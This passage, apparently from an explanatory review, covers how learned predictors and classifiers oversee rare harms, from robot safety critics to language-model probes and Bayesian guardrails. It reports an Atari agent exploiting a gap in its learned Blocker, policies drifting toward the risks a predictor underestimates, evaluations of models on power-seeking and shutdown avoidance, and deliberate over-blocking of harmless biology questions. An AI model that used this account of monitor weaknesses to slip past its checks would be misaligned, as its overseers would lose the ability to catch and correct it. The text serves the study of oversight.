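Angell's and Liu's methods both use the model's activations, which outside evaluators often can't access. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses models whose internals are hidden. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents general tools for studying rare responses and describes the field as still at an early stage.

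### Long tasks and unfamiliar prompts

Some harms need many actions, as when an agent weakens a security setting and much later runs a program that exploits the gap. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about are more like this than like a single token, which a filter could block. Angell and colleagues give a formula for whole conversations that multiplies the weights of all the turns and uses a simulated user to supply the replies, but they tested only single answers. The product of the weights becomes unreliable over long tasks, and any error in the simulated user's behaviour carries over to the estimate. Queries also become slow and resource-intensive if each one is a task that takes hours and needs its own test environment.

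The closest evidence on actions comes from multiple-choice questions. Jones and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether it would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy its own parameters elsewhere, while varying the instructions that set its role. They forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer. When no evaluation prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative, the forecasts were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler curve. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does when given tools and a task.

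An estimate for one prompt can be far off for another that means the same thing. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of their harmful questions in 25 ways each. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B was about 1 in 8 million with one wording and 28% with another. They reliably predicted the worst case among unseen prompts, but they had split the rewordings at random, so nearly every question in the unseen group also had rewordings in the measured group. The test doesn't cover new topics or new kinds of attack.

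Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every prompt the model could receive. If each prompt is at most $R$ times rarer under this distribution than in real use, the true rate of harm is at most $R$ times the rate under the broad distribution. With $R=1{,}000$, showing that a harm happens less than once in a million queries requires an estimate below one in a billion, the bottom of the benchmark's range. But if a prompt has 30 tokens and each is half as likely under the broad distribution, $R$ is already about a billion. The estimate would then have to be below 1 in $10^{15}$, a million times smaller than any probability in the benchmark.

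## Oversight that relies on a learned predictor of rare harm

An estimate of harm serves as oversight when it determines how an action is handled. A program can block an action whose estimated harm is too high, send it to a person, or penalise it in training so that the policy learns to avoid it. The predictor may be a cost critic, a classifier that sorts cases into harmful and harmless, or a system that weighs several theories about the world. In each case, the predictor makes most of the decisions without a person checking them.

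### A pre-trained critic as a filter

Srinivasan and colleagues train a safety critic where failures are tolerable, then use it to protect an agent on a harder version of the task. In one simulated test, a four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second, and the critic learned from the robot's falls. The robot then learned to walk at 0.4 metres per second while the critic filtered out risky actions and added a penalty during training. If every candidate action exceeded the risk threshold, the robot took the one with the lowest estimated risk. This usually steadied the robot but left it earning little reward for the rest of the episode.

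In this second phase the robot fell about 5 per cent of the time, a third as often as an unfiltered one. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the filtered agent fell about 1 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.2 made the agent take more risk, going directly between the pits instead of the long way round. These are useful gains, but a 5 per cent failure rate is still 500 times the delivery robot's.

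Their proof that the filter keeps the agent within its limit assumes that every safe state has a safe action, that the critic is exactly right, and that the critic's training data cover every state and action that comes up later. It also assumes that any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold. The delivery robot violates this last assumption when the threshold is 0.1, because a fall follows a loss of grip with probability 0.02. The operator could lower the threshold, but the critic would then have to be accurate at much smaller values.

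### A learned imitation of a human supervisor

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play slowed-down Atari games for about four and a half hours and block every action that was about to cause a catastrophe. They trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it then took over from the person at full speed. They set its threshold low enough to try to catch every catastrophe, and accepted the false alarms.

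The researchers chose which actions counted as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle into a zone at the bottom of the screen in *Pong* and shooting one's own barriers in *Space Invaders*. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games. In *Pong* it also worked on other agents, including one previously trained with rewards for entering the forbidden zone. Agents that received a large penalty but no blocking never stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong* this was mainly because of forgetting, so the Blocker had to stay on permanently.

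In *Road Runner*, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, and the first version of the Blocker failed to prevent it reliably. Deaths were rare for 16 million frames, then rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. An agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level than by moving on to the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but the agent found a spot at the top of the screen where the Blocker let it die, presumably because the scene looked unlike the training examples. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the network. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight, but never reached zero.

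The human labour depends on how often the agent attempts a catastrophe:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for each observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to learn from. For *Pong*, where the rule was simply to stay out of one part of the screen, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days.

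The person could also avert all of these catastrophes at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues point out that some failures become unavoidable hundreds of frames before they happen, and that preventing those takes a much better understanding of the game.

### Safety classifiers on language models

Language model developers now use learned predictors on a large scale. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 models and often passes a blocked request to a less capable model. OpenAI describes classifiers that read the activations of two of its GPT-5.6 models and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Other automated checks look across conversations for patterns that can't be seen at any single moment.

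Checking every request with a second language model could double the computation needed to answer it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) therefore trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that use activations the main model has already computed. When the probe was unsure, a language model decided. Using the language model for about 8 per cent of requests gave a lower error than using only the probe or only the language model, though the margins of error were wide.

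The probes' accuracy depended heavily on their training data. A simple probe trained on short prompts missed 14 per cent of short attacks but 99 per cent of attacks inside very long prompts. Another missed 10 per cent and 88 per cent respectively. Training on long prompts cut the miss rate on very long prompts to about 1 per cent but took 22 times as much compute. A redesigned probe trained only on short prompts missed 3 per cent of the attacks in very long prompts.

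Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a similar two-stage system for Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In a month-long trial on real traffic that left users' answers unchanged, a probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05 per cent of all exchanges. An earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points.

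A developer can also choose to be much more cautious. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers deliberately block so that fewer harmful ones get through. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than earlier models, and at launch Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions. Even the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Two months after launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had reduced these switches by about 85 per cent. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wider margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable there.

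### Blocking on a cautious bound

These predictors give a single score. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a guardrail that considers many theories of how the world works and blocks an action if any plausible theory gives it a probability of harm above a limit. Each theory has a posterior weight, which is its probability given the data so far. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and includes a theory in the plausible set $I^\alpha$ if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it.

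The guarantee follows from how the weight of the true theory, $\tau^*$, behaves. It can fall when the data happen to be misleading, but the chance that it ever drops below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times that starting value, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays in the set at every step. The highest estimate in the set is then at least as high as the true one:

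$$P(\text{harm}\mid a,\tau^*)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\in I^\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid a,\tau)$$

Suppose the delivery robot's operator starts with 1,000 equally plausible theories. One predicts a battery fire on 1 in 1,000 trips through a warm corridor, and the others predict none. For 95 per cent confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. If the limit is under 1 in 1,000, the fire theory can then block the corridor until the robot has made about 3,000 trips through it without a fire, which matches the rule of three. But the robot can't make those trips while the corridor is blocked, so the block is permanent unless evidence comes from somewhere else.

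Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated machine with ten options, whose rewards depended on one of 1,024 hidden patterns. A reward above a certain size blew up the machine and ended the episode. The 95 per cent guarantee again needs $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every option, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected very little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averaged the probability of harm over all the theories. The experiment therefore supports the bound but gives little reason to prefer the bound to the average in practice. A real system would also have to approximate the weights with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues list the network's errors as an open problem, including the possibility that the agent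 learns to find them.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would make predictions without pursuing goals of its own, as a guardrail to block or replace other systems' dangerous actions. It leaves open whether such a guardrail could guarantee absolute safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals. In a later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the guardrail withholds an output when the predicted log-odds of harm rise by a set amount compared with giving no output. For rare harms, this limits relative risk. Going from 1 to 2 in 10,000 raises the log-odds by 0.69, about as much as going from 10 to 18 per cent.

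LawZero, which is developing the Scientist AI, argues that accuracy and safety reinforce one another. For rare harms, the error would have to be small relative to the probability being estimated, which is difficult to achieve with scarce data. An estimate based on five falls has an error of about 0.45 in its log-odds, about two-thirds of the change that doubling the risk would produce.

### What an alarm is worth

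Suppose a predictor watches a million delivery trips, 100 of which would end in a fall. It raises an alarm on 95 per cent of those trips and on 1 per cent of the safe ones. That makes 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so under 1 per cent of the alarms are real. Lowering the false-alarm rate changes this much more than raising the detection rate could:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
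|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected gave false alarms on 0.7 per cent of ordinary coding requests and missed 8.6 per cent of short attacks. If 1 request in 10,000 were an attack, about 1 alarm in 78 would be for an attack.

A good predictor can still raise many false alarms. Only 2 per cent of the delivery robot's slips end in a fall, so a perfect critic that raised an alarm at every loss of grip would catch all the falls, but 98 per cent of its alarms would be false. If chance decides which slips end in a fall, more training cannot lower that rate.

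Whether the number of alarms is acceptable depends on the response to each one. If the robot stops for a minute, about 106 stops for each fall prevented may be acceptable. If a person spends ten minutes on each alarm, each fall prevented takes nearly 18 hours of work. Anthropic's switch to a weaker model causes little disruption, since the user still gets an answer. According to figures quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95 per cent of early Fable 5 sessions involved no switch. If 1 session in 20 did involve a switch and 1 in 10,000 was dangerous, at most 1 switch in 500 would have been necessary.

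Rechecking every alarm with a second predictor can reduce false alarms, but it also lowers the detection rate. If the second predictor has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, the false-alarm rate drops from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent and the detection rate from 95 to 90 per cent. Predictors with similar designs tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less often than two separate classifiers did, and worked better together.

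### Measuring what the predictor misses

The detection rate is much harder to measure than the false-alarm rate. The usual formula for the number of real harms $n$ needed to measure a rate of 95 per cent to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, gives

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times0.95\times0.05}{0.05^2}\approx 73$$

At a rate of 1 harm in 10,000 episodes, observing 73 harms takes about 730,000 episodes. The formula also slightly understates the uncertainty. If the predictor catches 69 of the 73, the exact confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 87 to 98.5 per cent. The log of 50,000 trips contains only five falls, and a predictor with a true detection rate of 55 per cent would catch all five about one time in twenty.

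The same log contains almost 50,000 safe trips, enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent to within 0.1 percentage points. Developers can therefore adjust a threshold precisely on ordinary traffic while knowing much less about what it misses there. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their thresholds so that the classifier would flag 0.1 per cent of a public collection of chats. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Both choices are reasonable for a product with many users. But a low flag rate alone is not evidence of safety, because a classifier that misses every harm can also have one.

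A filter also has to be inactive during the measurement, or it will prevent the harms the tester wants to count. Cunningham and colleagues could run their classifiers alongside the model without blocking its outputs, but doing the same with the delivery robot would mean letting 73 real falls happen.

### The case against relying on the predictor

The argument against this kind of oversight is that a predictor could be badly wrong for a long time before anyone noticed. Because few violations have been observed, the predictor's estimates are uncertain, and a policy that acts on them tends to favour actions whose risk the predictor underestimates. If the oversight works, it prevents the violations that would help correct these errors. Tests on known harms cannot replace that evidence, because new harms may look different. Each step of this argument has a good reply, but every reply has drawbacks.

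A developer can make estimates less uncertain by deliberately producing more examples of harm where they do no damage. Kramár and colleagues used attack prompts that security experts had written or checked, and also generated their own. Cunningham and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic conversations. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an outside test with harmless, dual-use (useful for both research and harm) and high-risk biology prompts. The best models refuse over 90 per cent of the high-risk prompts. With 400 high-risk prompts, a tester could measure a 90 per cent detection rate to within 3 percentage points.

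That figure would apply only to prompts like the staged ones. The probe that missed 14 per cent of short attacks and 99 per cent of long ones would have looked acceptable in a test made up of short prompts. Good staging also requires experts who know which cases to include, and Saunders and colleagues consider accurate simulation of people infeasible for many tasks. Since the tester decides how many harmful cases to include, the test can't be used to estimate how often such cases occur in normal use.

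A policy that picks the action with the lowest estimated danger favours actions whose danger the predictor underestimates, so a detection rate measured on randomly chosen actions overstates the protection. The *Road Runner* agent had millions of frames in which to find such an action. But in *Pong*, even an agent with an incentive to enter the forbidden zone never got past the Blocker, so a predictor of a simple enough harm may have no errors that an agent can exploit.

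For more complicated harms, the strongest reply is a limit that doesn't depend on prediction. A gate in front of the stairs keeps a robot off them whatever the critic estimates. Similarly, Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. Blocking almost all biology questions to Fable 5 came close to such a limit. The classifier still had to recognise biology, but biology questions are common, so a developer can collect plenty of them and measure how many the classifier misses. Such limits also block every harmless use they cover. Students and doctors lost access to Fable 5's answers on biology, and a gated robot can't carry parcels upstairs, so someone else has to.

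**Prevention removes evidence.** After a filter blocks an action, nobody knows whether harm would have followed. An operator who sees a year without falls can't tell from that alone whether the filter is excellent or the robot was never in danger. If the policy also learns to avoid the danger, even attempts at dangerous actions become rare, as they did in *Pong*.

An operator can recover some of this evidence by letting a random 1 per cent of flagged trips continue. With the numbers above, that would mean about 100 such trips per million, and one fall that stopping them would have prevented. Random audits of unflagged cases do no harm, but they find very little. Suppose a classifier catches 95 of the 100 harmful answers among a million. An auditor who reads 10,000 random unflagged answers will find an average of 0.05 of the five missed ones. If half of the missed answers are among the 1 per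 cent of unflagged answers with the highest scores, an auditor who reads only those will find 2.5 on average, but will never see the other half.

Near misses provide more data than accidents. The robot slips 50 times for every fall, and an operator can count slips without waiting for a fall. In the *Pong* experiment, every catastrophe that the person blocked became a training example. During pre-training, Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately chose actions whose estimated risk was just below the threshold, to learn where the boundary between safe and unsafe lay. But a near miss is informative only while its relation to the harm stays the same. If the robot starts to carry heavier parcels, the same number of slips could produce more falls. Some harms, such as a battery fire that starts without warning, have no near misses to count.

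**Harms unlike the known ones.** Suppose a predictor catches 95 per cent of falls on wet patches and 20 per cent of falls on polished floors. A test that includes only wet patches will show a detection rate of 95 per cent, but if future falls are split evenly between the two surfaces, the true rate will be 57.5 per cent. After outside researchers reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure applies only to the reported technique, and the new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests.

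The usual reply is caution about anything unfamiliar. Ju and colleagues base their walking robot's filter on the most pessimistic members of an ensemble, and use disagreement among the members to adjust how strongly the filter corrects the robot's actions. Saunders and colleagues suggest blocking an action that seems to lead somewhere new until a person has looked at it. But unfamiliar situations are far more common than accidents. If 2 per cent of trips contain something new, the robot stops 20,000 times in a million trips, or 200 times per fall, even if every fall happens on one of those trips. The members of an ensemble can also all predict that a familiar corridor is safe even though the battery could catch fire there.

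Bengio and colleagues' guardrail can in principle cover that case, because a theory that predicts fires keeps some weight before the first fire. It can also allow for faulty records. A theory about when harm happens and a theory about when harm is recorded make the same predictions until the recording fails, so no earlier data can favour one over the other. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail keeps both. But someone has to include the right theory at the start, and the small $\alpha$ that keeps unlikely theories under consideration also made the guardrail reject almost everything in the experiment.

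### When a ranking is enough

Objections to the predictor are weakest when oversight needs only a ranking. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful and a reviewer has time to read 1,000. If the predictor puts 60 of the harmful ones among its 1,000 highest scores, the reviewer finds 60, whereas a random selection would contain 0.1 on average. The reviewer would find the same 60 if every score were ten times too low, because the ranking would stay the same. Reading the selected conversations also directly checks the top of the ranking, but it doesn't reveal the other 40 harmful conversations.

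The first stage of a two-stage classifier works the same way, because it only has to choose which exchanges to examine more closely. A threshold that flags a fixed share of traffic also works this way. A company willing to refuse 1 request in 2,000 can refuse the ones with the highest scores without knowing the probability of harm for any of them.

A company that wants to declare the system safe needs that probability, and the limit on a single action has to be far stricter than the limit on a whole episode. In the experiment with the exploding machine, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed frequent explosions when the limit was 0.1 per choice. Twenty-five choices that each carry a risk of 0.1 give a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion. For a delivery robot that takes 200 steps per trip, a limit of one fall in 10,000 trips allows an average risk of only 1 in 2 million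 per step. A predictor can rank steps well by risk and still be far too inaccurate to confirm that the risk is that low.

It is usually better to test the filter and the policy together. By the rule of three, 300,000 trips without a fall would show that the filtered robot falls less than once in 100,000 trips. This takes fewer trips than measuring the detection rate, and if the filter works, few or no robots fall. But the count has to start again after every update to the policy or the filter.
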